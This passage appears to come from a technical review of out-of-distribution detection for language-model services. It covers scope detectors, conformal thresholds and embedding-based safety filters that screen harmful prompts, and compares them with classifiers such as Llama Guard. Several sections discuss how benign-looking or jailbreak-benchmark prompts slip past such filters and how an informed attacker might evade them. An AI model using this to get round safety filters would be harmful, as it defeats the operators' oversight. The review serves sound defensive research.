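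The experiments covered seven open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters: Llama 2 7B, three sizes of Qwen2.5, Mistral 7B, OLMo 2 7B and Falcon 7B. They included six tests, each repeated with five random splits of the data. The table below compares the linear gate with two distance scores at the same layer. Each cell gives the AUROC, then the share of test prompts flagged at the calibrated threshold.

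| In-distribution prompts | OOD prompts that trained the gate | Test prompts | Linear gate | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Inference pairs | Translation texts | 1.00, 100% | 1.00, 100% | 0.99, 98% |
| Travel requests | Other requests from the same collection | Banking requests | 0.98, 94% | 0.99, 92% | 0.94, 67% |
| Newsgroup posts | Short questions | Inference pairs | 0.75, 40% | 0.84, 0% | 0.80, 0% |
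| 38 banking intents | Unsupported banking requests | 39 other banking intents | 0.45, 4% | 0.70, 18% | 0.60, 9% |
| 38 banking intents | Newsgroup posts | Paraphrases of supported requests | 0.60, 13% | 1.00, 100% | 0.95, 73% |
| Film reviews | Inference pairs | More film reviews | 0.50, 6% | 0.50, 5% | 0.50, 5% |

The film reviews in the last row check for false alarms. All three scores flagged close to 5% of them, as they should. A high figure in the paraphrase row is also bad for the service, because those customers are asking for things it supports.

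The distance scores needed no OOD prompts to fit, but they used the layer that best separated in-distribution prompts from the gate's OOD sample. An operator without such a sample would have to choose a layer some other way.

### Good ranking without detection

The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.84 in the newsgroup test but detected none of the out-of-distribution inputs. This is possible because AUROC averages the detection rate over all false-alarm rates from 0% to 100%, while a service operates at only one of them.

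Suppose a detector catches nothing at false-alarm rates up to 5% and everything above that. Its AUROC, which is its average detection rate across all false-alarm rates, is 0.95. A detector with any AUROC up to 0.95 can therefore catch nothing at a 5% false-alarm rate. In the newsgroup test, the Mahalanobis distance must have caught about 88% of the inference pairs on average at false-alarm rates above 5% (0.84/0.95), but a shop cannot use a threshold that wrongly rejects a third of its customers' requests.

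The apparent difference between two topics is a poor predictor of how well the detector separates them. With travel requests as the in-distribution prompts, the Mahalanobis distance caught 92% of banking requests, even though both come from the same collection and have a similar style. It caught none of the inference pairs when newsgroup posts were in-distribution, although the two belong to different tasks. The variety of the in-distribution prompts probably explains this. Travel requests are short and alike, so even a moderately unusual request exceeds the threshold. Newsgroup posts cover many subjects and range from one-line replies to long technical messages, so the threshold, which is set by the strangest 5% of them, is much higher.

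A score that misses most out-of-scope prompts may still reveal a change in the traffic as a whole. On the unsupported banking intents, the Mahalanobis distance flagged only 18% of prompts, but the e-process raised an alarm in 76% of the shuffled test streams. Paraphrases also triggered the alarm every time, so the operator would have to read some of the flagged prompts to find out what had changed.

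### Wording and meaning

In the two banking tests, which share the same supported intents, both distance scores flagged new wording far more often than new intents.

A hidden state reflects both what a prompt asks for and how it is phrased, because both affect which words are likely to come next. Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to directions in which the reference data vary more, which may explain why phrasing counted for more. The reference data vary a lot in the directions that represent banking topics, because they cover 38 supported intents. They vary much less in style, because all the queries come from one collection. A small shift in style can therefore add more to the distance than a large shift in topic.

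Moving the threshold would not solve this. All the paraphrases scored above the calibrated threshold, so accepting them would require a higher one. The detector would then catch even fewer than 18% of the unsupported requests.

A better remedy is to add varied wordings to the reference set, so that the covariance matrix accounts for normal variation in style. Adding them only to the calibration set would help less. Suppose a tenth of the calibration prompts were paraphrases and all of them scored higher than the rest. A 5% threshold would then fall in the middle of the paraphrases' scores. It would still reject about half of the reworded requests and would detect at most 18% of unsupported requests.

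### The linear gate's headline result

Li, Wang and colleagues conclude from a separate comparison with Llama 2 7B that the linear gate outperforms standard detectors. The table gives some of the AUROCs, with columns labelled by in-distribution data.

| Detector | Trained on OOD prompts? | Film reviews | Newsgroup posts | Banking requests (CLINC) | Travel requests (CLINC) | Banking intents (Banking77) |
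|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance | No | 0.996 | 0.866 | 0.534 | 0.636 | 0.418 |
| Mahalanobis distance | No | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.799 | 0.861 | 0.671 |
| Directional gate | Yes | 0.997 | 0.977 | 0.804 | 0.809 | 0.700 |
| Linear gate | Yes | 1.000 | 0.986 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.958 |

The linear gate had two advantages in this comparison. It was trained on labelled OOD prompts, while the distance scores used none. It also used the best layer, whereas the paper describes the competing methods as final-output or final-layer detectors. So the results do not show that a linear score is better than a distance when both have the same information.

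The directional gate's results suggest that OOD examples alone are not enough to separate the intents well. This gate measures how far a prompt lies along the line from the average in-distribution hidden state to the average OOD one. On the three intent datasets, it did about as well as the Mahalanobis distance. Only the linear gate, which can weight every coordinate separately, separated the intents well. The cosine results for Banking77 may be wrong, because both the AUROC and the FPR@95 match those of an unrelated score to four decimal places.

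#### Two results for the same banking intents

The linear gate has an AUROC of 0.958 on Banking77 in this comparison but only 0.45, slightly worse than chance, in the earlier test with 38 supported intents. Li, Wang and colleagues do not explain the difference. In their appendix, they list unsupported Banking77 requests as the OOD training prompts for the gate that scored 0.45. The test used all 39 of the dataset's other intents as OOD. If the appendix is right, the gate trained on requests with the same intents as the test requests, so it should have done well.

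The training prompts are a more likely cause of the gap than the choice of model, since the paper reports weak results on this split across models. The Mahalanobis distance, which is not trained on OOD prompts, has similar AUROCs in the two experiments (0.67 and 0.70), while the gate's result fell sharply. The gate in the paraphrase test was trained on newsgroup posts. If the gate that scored 0.45 was too, it would have learned to tell banking queries from newsgroup posts, which would not help it tell one banking intent from another. This explanation contradicts the appendix, so it remains a guess.

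If the guess is correct, a shop could expect about 0.958 only when it already has examples of the unsupported requests it will receive. The newsgroup test supports this reading, because a gate trained on short questions missed most of the inference pairs, and its detection rate had a standard deviation of 26 percentage points between random splits. Training on a different kind of sample was enough only when the test texts were very far from the reference data. For example, a gate trained to separate film reviews from inference pairs also caught all the translation texts.

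#### Conformal and tuned thresholds

Li, Wang and colleagues also compared the gate's conformal threshold with one tuned on labelled validation data. On four of the five datasets, the tuned threshold caused no false alarms and caught 93% to 95% of OOD prompts. The conformal threshold caught all the OOD prompts on those datasets, but flagged 1% to 9% of in-distribution prompts. On Banking77, the two thresholds gave nearly identical results.

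An operator might reasonably prefer the tuned results, because a conformal threshold allows false alarms up to the target rate even when the two kinds of prompt are separated well enough to avoid them. But a conformal threshold needs no OOD prompts, and its bound on false alarms holds even when the separation is poor.

### Features that change from layer to layer

Shaheen and Mendelson developed a scope detector that relies on sparse autoencoders and uses neither OOD examples nor distance. A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents a hidden state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features correspond to a concept or pattern that a person can recognise.

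At each layer, the detector discards features that are common in all kinds of text and keeps the ten strongest of the rest. From in-scope prompts, it then estimates how often feature j at one layer follows feature i at the layer before:

p(j | i) = (C(i, j) + α) / (N(i) + αD).

Here C(i, j) is the number of prompts in which the two features appeared in that order, N(i) is the total of these counts for feature i, and D is the number of features, about 16,000. The small constant α keeps the probability of unseen pairs above zero. The anomaly score is the average of −log p(j | i) over all pairs of active features in neighbouring layers. A question about a rash would get a high score if it activated pairs that rarely or never occur in shop requests.

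An early experiment tested whether the order of features matters. On 12 pairs of datasets, a simpler score that recorded only which individual features had occurred had an average AUROC of 0.845. Recording pairs of features from neighbouring layers raised it to 0.916, and sequences of three gave 0.913. Even with pairs of features, a threshold that caught 95% of OOD texts would also have rejected 39% of in-scope ones (the FPR@95).

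The full detector was also much worse at flagging near-OOD inputs than far-OOD ones. On two collections of assistant requests and one of news items, it was competitive with a strong method that compares a text's probability before and after fine-tuning. But with Gemma 2 2B, the smaller of the two models tested, its performance fell sharply on CLINC's 150 intents. Shaheen and Mendelson suggest that the features are too coarse, so many different intents activate the same ones, a problem that changing the threshold could not fix.

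One practical option is to use a second model for the difficult cases. In *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, Zaera, Popa and colleagues estimate the uncertainty of an intent classifier from a working system that handles tens of thousands of interactions a day, then send the uncertain cases to a fine-tuned language model.

### Switching off neurons until the answer changes

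Gupta and colleagues built a detector for medical models that measures how easily an answer changes when some of the model's neurons (the individual units in a layer) are disabled. They expected a specialised model to store knowledge of its own field redundantly across many neurons, so changing its answer to a familiar question should require disabling more neurons than changing its answer to an unfamiliar one.

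The detector works as follows.

1. The model answers the prompt normally.
2. The detector finds the 30 most active neurons in one layer at the last token of the answer.
3. It switches off five of them and has the model answer again. GPT-4o-mini, a separate language model, judges whether the meaning has changed.
4. If it has not, the detector switches off five more and repeats the comparison, up to a limit of 30.
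5. The anomaly score is 1 minus the share of the layer's neurons that were off when the answer changed.

It does this at layers 7, 15 and 22, computes a conformal p-value for each layer, and combines the three p-values by doubling their mean. The method needs the model's answer, so it cannot reject a prompt before the model responds.

The experiments used EYE-LLaMA and MentaLLaMA. The OOD questions came from COVID-QA, which contains questions about scientific articles on COVID-19, and MedMCQA, which contains multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. The table gives the AUROC for the full method and three of its baselines.

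| Method | EYE-LLaMA, COVID-QA | EYE-LLaMA, MedMCQA | MentaLLaMA, COVID-QA | MentaLLaMA, MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score, layer 7 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| One p-value, layer 7 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Majority vote of three layers | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Merged p-values | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

When each model's in-distribution data served as OOD data for the other, the AUROC was 0.82 for EYE-LLaMA and 0.93 for MentaLLaMA.

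All the baselines are variants of the same dropout method, so the results do not show whether the method beats a simple distance measure. MentaLLaMA's own data are long social-media posts with instructions, and the exam questions are much shorter, so prompt length alone might separate them well.

The gap between the first two rows is also hard to explain. A conformal p-value falls as the raw score rises, so with one layer and a fixed calibration set, both should rank prompts in almost the same order and have almost the same AUROC. Yet the reported AUROC rises from 0.53 to 0.77 in one case and from 0.73 to 0.93 in another, so something else must differ between the two calculations. They could handle prompts whose answers never changed differently, since the score is undefined for those prompts, but at layer 7 these were only about 9% of EYE-LLaMA's calibration prompts.

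The score also seems to depend on a question's format. Gupta and colleagues examined 500 eye-care prompts whose answers changed after at most 10 neurons were turned off, and about 41% were multiple-choice. Of 54 prompts whose answers changed only after more than 30 neurons were turned off, 10% were multiple-choice. MedMCQA consists entirely of multiple-choice questions, which may partly explain why the method did better on it than on COVID-QA. With EYE-LLaMA, a multiple-choice question about eyes could therefore look unfamiliar because of its format, much as the reworded banking requests looked unfamiliar because of their style.

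#### The false-alarm bound in practice

Gupta and colleagues measured false-alarm rates at targets from 0% to 50%. EYE-LLaMA's rate stayed within every target, but MentaLLaMA's exceeded some of the higher ones. The researchers attribute this to calibration data that did not represent the training distribution well enough. However, the calibration and test prompts came from random splits of the same data, so they should have been exchangeable whether or not they represented the training data.

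The rule for missing scores may also be a cause. If an answer never changes at one layer, the detector merges only the p-values from the other layers. The set of layers then depends on the prompt, and the proof for merged p-values does not cover that case. Chance may also have contributed, since the results are averages over only five splits.

This detector may stay within a low target simply by flagging few or no prompts. It switches off neurons in steps of five, so each layer can give only six different scores, and many calibration prompts share a score. In a test at layer 15 of EYE-LLaMA, 59% of answers to in-domain questions had changed by the time 10 neurons were off. If, say, 30% had changed after the first five, no prompt could have a p-value below 30% at that layer, so that layer alone could never flag anything at a 5% target. Smaller steps would give more distinct scores but require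 more answers from the model.

Gupta and colleagues describe their method as the first they know of to detect OOD inputs to language models with theoretical guarantees. However, *SConU* (2025) had already used conformal p-values to test whether a sample's uncertainty differs from that of the calibration set, though for the somewhat different purpose of controlling how often prediction sets miss the correct answer.

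### Uncertainty in benchmark scores

Benchmark results also depend on which examples happen to be in the test set. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (Novello, Dalmau and Andeol, 2024) proposes a more cautious AUROC that accounts for this. It replaces the measured false-alarm rate at every threshold with an upper limit, using the corrections from Bates and colleagues, which again hold with probability at least 1 − δ.

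The simplest correction, which adds the same amount everywhere, raises every false-alarm rate by

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n),

where n is the number of in-distribution test examples. With δ = 0.01, this is 1.6 percentage points for 10,000 examples and 16 points for 100. The AUROC can fall by up to the same amount.

Novello and colleagues used a tighter correction on OpenOOD, a benchmark for image classifiers, which lowered most AUROCs by one to two points out of 100. On a near-OOD test with small photographs, the nearest-neighbour score fell from 90.7 to 89.7. Corrections were often larger on ADBench, a collection of anomaly-detection tasks whose test sets are generally smaller. On one small dataset, the AUROC of an isolation forest fell from 70 to 54 with δ = 0.05.

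The lower figures are cautious estimates of the same detectors' performance, useful to someone who has to certify a detector before deployment. The correction covers only uncertainty about false alarms, so a small sample of OOD inputs can still make the detection rate look too high or too low. It also does not test whether one detector is better than another. Two detectors scored on the same test examples share much of the same sampling error, so the difference between their scores may be more reliable than either score alone.

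### Results on newer models

No known test of these detectors uses a language model released in 2026. The models in *SCOPE* date from 2023 and 2024. Shaheen and Mendelson used Gemma 2, and both medical models derive from Llama 2.

The conformal bound applies to any model, and any model can show a gap between AUROC and detection. How well newer models separate similar intents is less certain. Li, Wang and colleagues found that the linear gate's AUROC generally rose with size across Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Three sizes from one family are weak evidence about much larger models, especially since Liu and colleagues found that Mahalanobis distance did not improve steadily with size.

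A shop can get more relevant evidence from its own traffic. It could leave all payment questions out of the reference and calibration sets, treat them as unsupported, and count how many the detector flags at the calibrated threshold. Repeating this for each topic would show how well the detector handles near-OOD requests with the model the shop uses. The shop should also test reworded versions of supported requests, preferably written by real customers, because a high detection rate is of little use if the detector flags those too.

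## Does an unusual prompt mean a harmful one?

An anomaly detector could also serve as a safety filter if harmful prompts were unusual and harmless ones mostly were not. That may not hold for the shop, where the request about the stolen card is harmful but looks ordinary, and the question about the rash is unusual but harmless. Still, anomaly detection might avoid a weakness in the way safety filters are usually built.

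### The case for modelling acceptable use

Most safety filters are classifiers trained on harmful prompts. Ganguly and colleagues describe this as a cat-and-mouse game. An attacker needs only one kind of prompt that the classifier has not seen, and new attacks appear faster than defenders extend their list of known harms.

One proposal is to model acceptable use, so that the filter checks whether a prompt still looks like typical safe usage rather than whether it looks like a known bad prompt. Such a filter can be built without harmful examples or assumptions about what the next attack will look like.

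The argument depends on two assumptions, that safe prompts occupy a fairly compact region of embedding space and that harmful prompts fall outside it. Ganguly and colleagues support the second by arguing that adversarial prompts have to deviate from natural language to exploit a model's weaknesses. That may be true of attacks that rely on strange text, but a harmful request can also be written in plain words, like the one about the stolen card.

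### Four features from three embedding models

Their detector, T3, works in four steps.

1. Three embedding models (Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2) each embed the prompt, and the detector scales the embeddings to length 1.
2. In each embedding space, the detector computes four features that compare the prompt with a reference set of safe prompts.
3. It joins the results into a list of 12 numbers.
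4. A model fitted only on the lists for safe prompts gives the anomaly score. This is either a one-class SVM or a Gaussian mixture, which describes the data as several overlapping bell-shaped clouds.

The four features depend on a ball drawn around each prompt. The ball reaches as far as the prompt's k-th nearest neighbour among the other prompts in its own set, reference or test. The table describes the features for m reference prompts and n test prompts.

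| Feature | What it measures | Average for safe prompts | Depends on other test prompts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 if the prompt lies in any reference prompt's ball, otherwise 0 | Approaches 1 as m grows | No |
| Density | Number of reference balls that contain the prompt, divided by km | 1/m | No |
| Recall | Share of reference prompts inside the prompt's own ball | k/n | Yes |
| Coverage | 1 if at least one reference prompt lies inside the prompt's own ball, otherwise 0 | At most 1 − (1 − k/n)ᵐ | Yes |

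The main experiments used about 40,000 safe prompts from the instruction datasets Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant. Ganguly and colleagues split the reference set in half to avoid comparing prompts with themselves. Fewer prompts may be enough, since the AUROC reached about 0.90 with 1,000.

### Results on tweets and on requests

Ganguly and colleagues define FPR@95 as a false-alarm rate, but their figures seem to be the share of harmful prompts that the detector misses when it flags 5% of safe prompts. Both conventions are in use. In one test with 46 harmful prompts and 250 safe ones, they report 4.35%, which matches 2 of the harmful prompts but no whole number of the safe ones. In another with 600 toxic prompts and 1,500 safe ones, they report 22.17%, which matches 133 of the toxic prompts but no whole number of the safe ones.

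The table uses this reading. It compares the one-class SVM version of T3 with a one-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier. Llama Guard's score is the probability it gives to the answer "safe".

| Harmful test set | Type of text | T3 AUROC | Missed by T3 | Missed by Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | Tweets | 0.99 | 2.0% | 70.0% |
| HatEval | Tweets | 0.99 | 4.1% | 48.6% |
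| CivilComments | Online comments | 0.97 | 17.2% | 82.1% |
| AdvBench | Requests | 0.96 | 17.3% | 75.0% |
| JailbreakBench | Requests | 0.86 | 45.4% | 66.9% |
| HarmBench | Requests | 0.81 | 58.5% | 36.0% |
| MaliciousInstruct | Requests | 0.76 | 68.0% | 93.0% |
| XSTest | Requests | 0.58 | 87.6% | 91.0% |

The AUROC on OffensEval was 0.994. The Gaussian mixture showed a similar pattern but did better on XSTest, with an AUROC of 0.68.

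Ganguly and colleagues describe T3 as state of the art across 18 benchmarks, but their tables don't fully support this. DuoGuard, a small trained classifier, had AUROCs of 0.85 on BeaverTails and 0.84 on XSTest, compared with 0.73 and 0.68 for the better version of T3. On CivilComments, the commercial Perspective API missed 14.1% of harmful comments, fewer than T3. The paper also reports a 37-fold improvement over the best baseline on OffensEval, using DuoGuard's miss rate of 75.2% as that baseline. The Perspective API missed 51.7% in the same table, so the improvement was about 26-fold.

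Nine older OOD methods did far worse. Most were designed for image classifiers, and Ganguly and colleagues adapted them to text embeddings. On the six toxicity sets, 50 of the nine methods' 54 miss rates were above 90%.

Even with T3's best result, most flagged prompts would be harmless if harmful ones were rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 prompts are harmful. With the OffensEval figures, the detector would catch 98 of them and flag 4,995 safe prompts, so about 2% of flagged prompts would be harmful. With the HarmBench figures, the share would be less than 1%.

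### Source or harm?

T3 did best on tweets and much worse on harmful requests, except those in AdvBench. The safe prompts were instructions, and a tweet differs from an instruction whether or not it is offensive. The detector may therefore be picking up where text comes from rather than whether it is harmful. This is an interpretation of the tables, and Ganguly and colleagues did not test it directly.

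A simple test would be to compare how often T3 flags harmless and offensive tweets. OffensEval and HatEval were built for classification and include both. If T3 flagged the two kinds equally often, its score on these datasets would not show that it detects harm. The paper reports no such comparison.

The same doubt applies to T3's results in specialised fields. T3 had AUROCs above 0.995 on harmful prompts about coding and human resources, but these were compared with general safe prompts rather than harmless questions on the same subjects, so a detector that flagged every coding question would do just as well.

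The multilingual results have this problem too. The one-class SVM's AUROC was between 0.977 and 0.982 for each of 14 languages in one benchmark. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that harmful content leaves the same geometric signature in every language. But they describe the safe training text as English, and they did not compare harmful German prompts with harmless German ones. A detector could get consistent results by treating every language other than English as unusual.

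Ganguly and colleagues also tested T3 on WildGuardMix, another collection of prompts. They counted a prompt as harmful if it was labelled harmful or was adversarial in form, so flagging a harmless prompt written in an adversarial style counted as a correct detection. On the human-labelled part of the collection, T3 still missed at least 37% of the prompts counted as harmful.

#### Tests that hold the source more constant

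The best evidence that T3 detects more than a prompt's source comes from OR-Bench, a benchmark for over-refusal (refusing harmless requests), which supplied both the toxic prompts and the safe prompts on sensitive subjects. T3's AUROC was 0.91 with the Gaussian mixture and 0.93 with the one-class SVM. At best, it missed 22.2% of toxic prompts, while Llama Guard missed 14.8%. Ganguly and colleagues suggest that Llama Guard overfits to this dataset. Another possibility is that a classifier trained to recognise harm does better than T3 when a prompt's source doesn't indicate whether it is toxic.

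For this test, however, the researchers fitted T3 on 3,500 of OR-Bench's own safe prompts, so its training data already included sensitive but harmless requests. The result does not show how often a detector fitted on ordinary instructions would reject such requests. If the reported figures are shares of toxic prompts missed, they also do not measure over-refusal, because the threshold then rejects 5% of safe prompts for every detector. In that case, the paper's claim of 75% fewer over-refusals would not follow from them.

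Another test used pairs of responses from Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset, in which people had chosen one response and rejected the other. Ganguly and colleagues treated the chosen responses as safe and the rejected ones as harmful. No method did much better than chance. The test was hard because the embeddings of the two responses often had a cosine similarity above 0.95, and the responses sometimes differed by a single word. The labels were also imperfect, because people can reject a response for being less helpful rather than harmful, and many of the chosen responses contained profanity.

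Ganguly and colleagues conclude that their approach depends on choosing the safe examples carefully. Their appendix lists hh-rlhf as a fourth source of safe prompts for the main experiments, but the main text lists only three. If the appendix is right, the reference set may have included some of the material they blame for the failure.

The reported results were much better when the safe examples were mathematics problems and the OOD texts concerned philosophy, literature or cooking. Nearly all the methods worked very well in this setting, including older ones that failed on harmful content. Because a question about cooking is not harmful, this success supports using the detectors to enforce a scope but does not show that they can detect harm.

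#### Requests written to look ordinary

Inputs chosen to look ordinary can escape detectors of this kind, because the score measures only how ordinary an input looks. In one experiment, however, T3 trained on 1,250 safe prompts from Dolly missed only two of the 46 requests in HILL, a set of harmful requests written to seem innocent. All 46 came from one rewriting method, so they may share a style that the detector could pick up, as the distance scores did with the banking paraphrases. The requests were also not designed to evade T3, and an attacker who knew about the detector could choose different ones.

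### How other test prompts affect the score

Recall and coverage depend on which other prompts are in the test batch. This matters for a live service such as the shop, where a harmful prompt might arrive among ordinary ones, whereas a benchmark tests hundreds or thousands of harmful texts from one collection together.

Take the simplest case, with k = 1 and equally many reference and test prompts. Coverage is then 1 if the nearest prompt in the two sets combined is a reference prompt. For an ordinary prompt in a batch of ordinary prompts, either set is equally likely to supply the nearest one, so coverage averages 50%. (The limiting formula in the paper gives 63%, but its general argument does not depend on this.)

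Now suppose the batch contains thousands of offensive tweets. Near one of them in embedding space, other tweets from the batch might be ten times as common as reference prompts. The nearest prompt would be a reference prompt only about one time in 11, or 9%. Coverage falls sharply, which gives the detector a strong signal.

If the same tweet is the only unusual prompt in a batch, all the other test prompts come from the same distribution as the reference prompts. The prompt nearest to it is then again equally likely to come from either set, however far away the tweet lies. By the rank argument, the same holds for recall and for any k, so these two features contain no information about such a prompt. Ganguly and colleagues prove that their features can detect a difference between distributions, but the proofs assume that every test prompt comes from the harmful distribution.

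An experiment in the T3 paper's appendix shows how much the detector relies on these features. It tested three versions of T3 on four collections of harmful text.

| Features used | Harmful texts missed |
|---|---|
| Precision and density | 21% to 35% |
| Recall and coverage | 0.1% to 3.9% |
| All four | 0.1% to 1.6% |

A service that checks prompts one at a time should expect results closer to the first row, since only the precision and density features would help with a single prompt. Even those figures come from texts that may not share a source with the safe prompts. The experiment must also have used a different set-up from the main one, because the full detector missed at most 1.6% of RealToxicityPrompts here, compared with 16.7% in the main results.

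Recall also depends on batch size. With k = 5, average recall for safe prompts is 0.005 in a batch of 1,000 and 0.16 in a batch of 32. A model fitted on large batches would rate ordinary prompts in small batches as highly unusual, so the operator would have to refit it for the batch size in use. In a batch of five or fewer, no prompt has a fifth neighbour, so recall and coverage are undefined. Adding stored safe prompts would keep the batch size constant, but both features would still be uninformative for a lone harmful prompt.

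Ganguly and colleagues built T3 into a serving system with batches of 32. It added at most 6% to generation time, but they did not report detection accuracy for this set-up. The batch features would be more useful for detecting many similar harmful prompts, for example when reviewing a day's logs.

### When harmful prompts are too typical

Plain distance scores avoid the batch problem, but they did poorly in the same paper. On the toxicity sets, nearest-neighbour distance had AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.84, and Mahalanobis distance between 0.62 and 0.73. At the usual threshold, both missed more than 80% of the harmful texts in every set. Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.944 in the researchers' earlier demonstration with 2,000 toxic texts. Its performance evidently depends heavily on which safe and toxic examples are used.

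On the six sets of harmful requests, the plain scores were often higher for safe prompts than for harmful ones, so an operator who rejected the prompts with the highest scores would mostly have rejected safe ones. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC below 0.5 on five of the sets, and nearest-neighbour distance on four. On MaliciousInstruct, the AUROC for Mahalanobis distance was 0.22, which means that a random safe prompt looked more unusual than a random harmful one 78% of the time.

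A likely reason is that the safe prompts were more varied. They included long instructions on many subjects, some with pasted text, while harmful requests in benchmarks tend to be short and conventionally phrased. A short harmful request can therefore lie closer to the average than a long request for help with a spreadsheet. Something similar may explain why Xiao and Fan's spam messages lay closer to the reference messages than legitimate ones did.

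This may also help explain how T3 detects some requests that plain distance ranks as ordinary. T3 fits a distribution to its features, so a prompt can get a high score if its density is either unusually high or unusually low. On AdvBench, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.27, while T3 reached up to 0.97. T3 could be detecting some of these prompts because they are too typical, although the other AdvBench prompts in the batch may also have helped.

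Larger embedding models did not improve T3. With 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter embedding models, the older methods mostly improved slightly, but the one-class SVM version of T3 missed about 40% of OffensEval, up from 2.0% in the main experiment. Ganguly and colleagues do not explain the increase, but they may have replaced the three embedding models with one, which would leave T3 with fewer features. Either way, the result is hard to reconcile with their remark that T3 works well with different embedding models.

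### Adding the model's response

A prompt can be ambiguous even when the response is clear. A question about how to kill a child sounds violent, but a programmer may be asking about a child process in an operating system, and the response shows how the model interpreted the question. *PROOD* (Tint, 2025) therefore scores the prompt and the response together.

The operator first names a category to detect, such as "toxic" or "impossible to answer". The method then works as follows.

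1. Llama 3 writes 200 prompts that fit the category and 200 that do not. Each has to contain a word drawn at random from a list of 1,000 common words, which makes the prompts more varied.
2. The model answers each prompt. The method embeds the prompt and the answer separately and joins the two embeddings into one list, Z.
3. It fits one Gaussian distribution to the examples that fit the category (p₊) and another to those that do not (p₋).
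4. It scores a new prompt and response by log [p₊(Z) / p₋(Z)].

Step 3 would normally require a full covariance matrix, but 200 examples are too few to determine one, so Tint keeps only the variance of each coordinate and the covariance between matching coordinates of the prompt and the response. With a full matrix, the detector failed completely on all three benchmarks.

The method recalculates the score after each token the model writes, and stops once the probability of the category rises above 99% or falls below 1%. If neither happens within 20 tokens, it accepts the prompt. The shop would have to let the model begin an answer, but could hold back the first 20 tokens until the check finished.

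Tint measured performance mainly by the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of target prompts the detector catches. A perfect detector scores 1. On OR-Bench, the score is an average over the categories.

| Method | Questions needing missing tools | OR-Bench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROOD | 0.987 | 0.927 | 0.934 |
| COOD, an earlier concept-based detector | 0.943 | 0.891 | 0.871 |
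| GPT-4 asked to judge the prompt | 0.805 | 0.911 | 0.784 |
| Cosine distance | 0.692 | 0.744 | 0.731 |

The results in the first and last columns may again reflect differences in source, because the harmless prompts came from a separate collection of instructions. But PROOD was trained on synthetic examples, not on either collection, so it had less chance to learn that difference. The OR-Bench test is the fairest of the three because its 100 safe and 100 toxic prompts per category came from the same benchmark. PROOD's lead over GPT-4 on that test was small.

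Some of the baseline figures cannot be right. Tint gives COOD an AUROC of 0.821 and an FPR@95 of 7.8% on AdvBench. A detector that catches 95% of harmful prompts with a false-alarm rate of 7.8% must have an AUROC of at least 0.95 × 0.922, or 0.876. The figures for cosine distance conflict in the same way on two benchmarks. PROOD's figures are consistent, but these errors make its lead over COOD and cosine distance less certain.

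Tint did not test PROOD without the response, so the benefit of including it has to be inferred. One tested variant seems to apply COOD's scoring rule to the prompt and response together. Its F1 score was higher than that of COOD on prompts alone on all three benchmarks, including AdvBench, where it was 0.922 compared with 0.871. This suggests that the response helps, although the two versions may differ in other details.

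PROOD detects only the categories that the operator has named, so it lacks the main advantage of modelling acceptable use. It would miss a new kind of harm until someone added it to the list. Adding a category is fairly easy, however, because the model generates examples from a short label and the operator doesn't have to collect real attacks.

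## When do the guarantees stop holding?

A conformal threshold limits the average false alarm rate across all ordinary prompts, and only while new prompts remain exchangeable with the calibration set. A shop that meets its 1% target can still wrongly flag too many prompts from one kind of customer, and it may exceed the target once its traffic changes.

### Averages over unequal groups

Suppose 90% of the shop's customers write in English, and the detector flags 0.5% of their ordinary prompts and 5.5% of ordinary prompts in other languages. The overall rate is then 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5.5% = 1%, which meets the shop's target. But customers who write in other languages are 11 times as likely to be turned away, and their prompts account for more than half of all false alarms.

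Statisticians call a guarantee that averages over all inputs marginal. A conditional guarantee would hold for each input separately.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) reviews proofs by Vovk, and later by Lei and Wasserman, that no useful method can guarantee conditional coverage for every possible distribution. If the inputs vary continuously, a method with that guarantee would have to produce prediction intervals that are infinitely long on average. This is because a finite set of examples cannot rule out that the answers behave differently at one particular input.

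A conditional guarantee would limit a detector's false-alarm rate on every kind of ordinary request, not just on average. Suppose one in a million ordinary requests to a shop's language model is about a rash. A calibration set of 1,000 prompts has a 99.9% chance of containing no such request, so it usually looks just like one from a shop whose customers never ask about rashes. A detector that kept the false-alarm rate on rash questions at or below 1% in the first shop could therefore flag them at most about 1.1% of the time in the second, where they are out of distribution. The same argument works for any other prompt, so a detector with a conditional guarantee would catch almost no out-of-distribution prompts.

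The shop could make a weaker promise that covers only groups making up at least 10% of ordinary traffic. An overall false-alarm target of 0.1% would be enough, because even if every false alarm fell on one such group, that group's rate would be at most 1%. But the higher threshold would also miss more unsupported requests.

Barber and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the data without prediction intervals about as wide as those with 99.5% coverage overall. The reason is easy to see with a detector that flags 1% of ordinary prompts. All of its false alarms fall among the 10% of ordinary prompts with the highest scores, so the false-alarm rate in that group is 10%.

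The shop could limit the guarantee to groups of similar prompts, such as all those within some distance of a given point in embedding space. But Barber and colleagues show that if the guarantee has to hold for all exchangeable data, this is no easier when the space has at least 2n + 1 dimensions, where n is the number of examples. With 1,000 examples, the threshold is 2,001 dimensions. The shop has to choose a short list of groups instead.

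### Thresholds for chosen groups

The simplest method is Mondrian conformal prediction, the separate calibration already described for topics. In the example, it would lower the threshold for English and raise it for other languages, so that both groups had a false-alarm rate of about 1%. The detector would then catch more unsupported requests in English and fewer in other languages.

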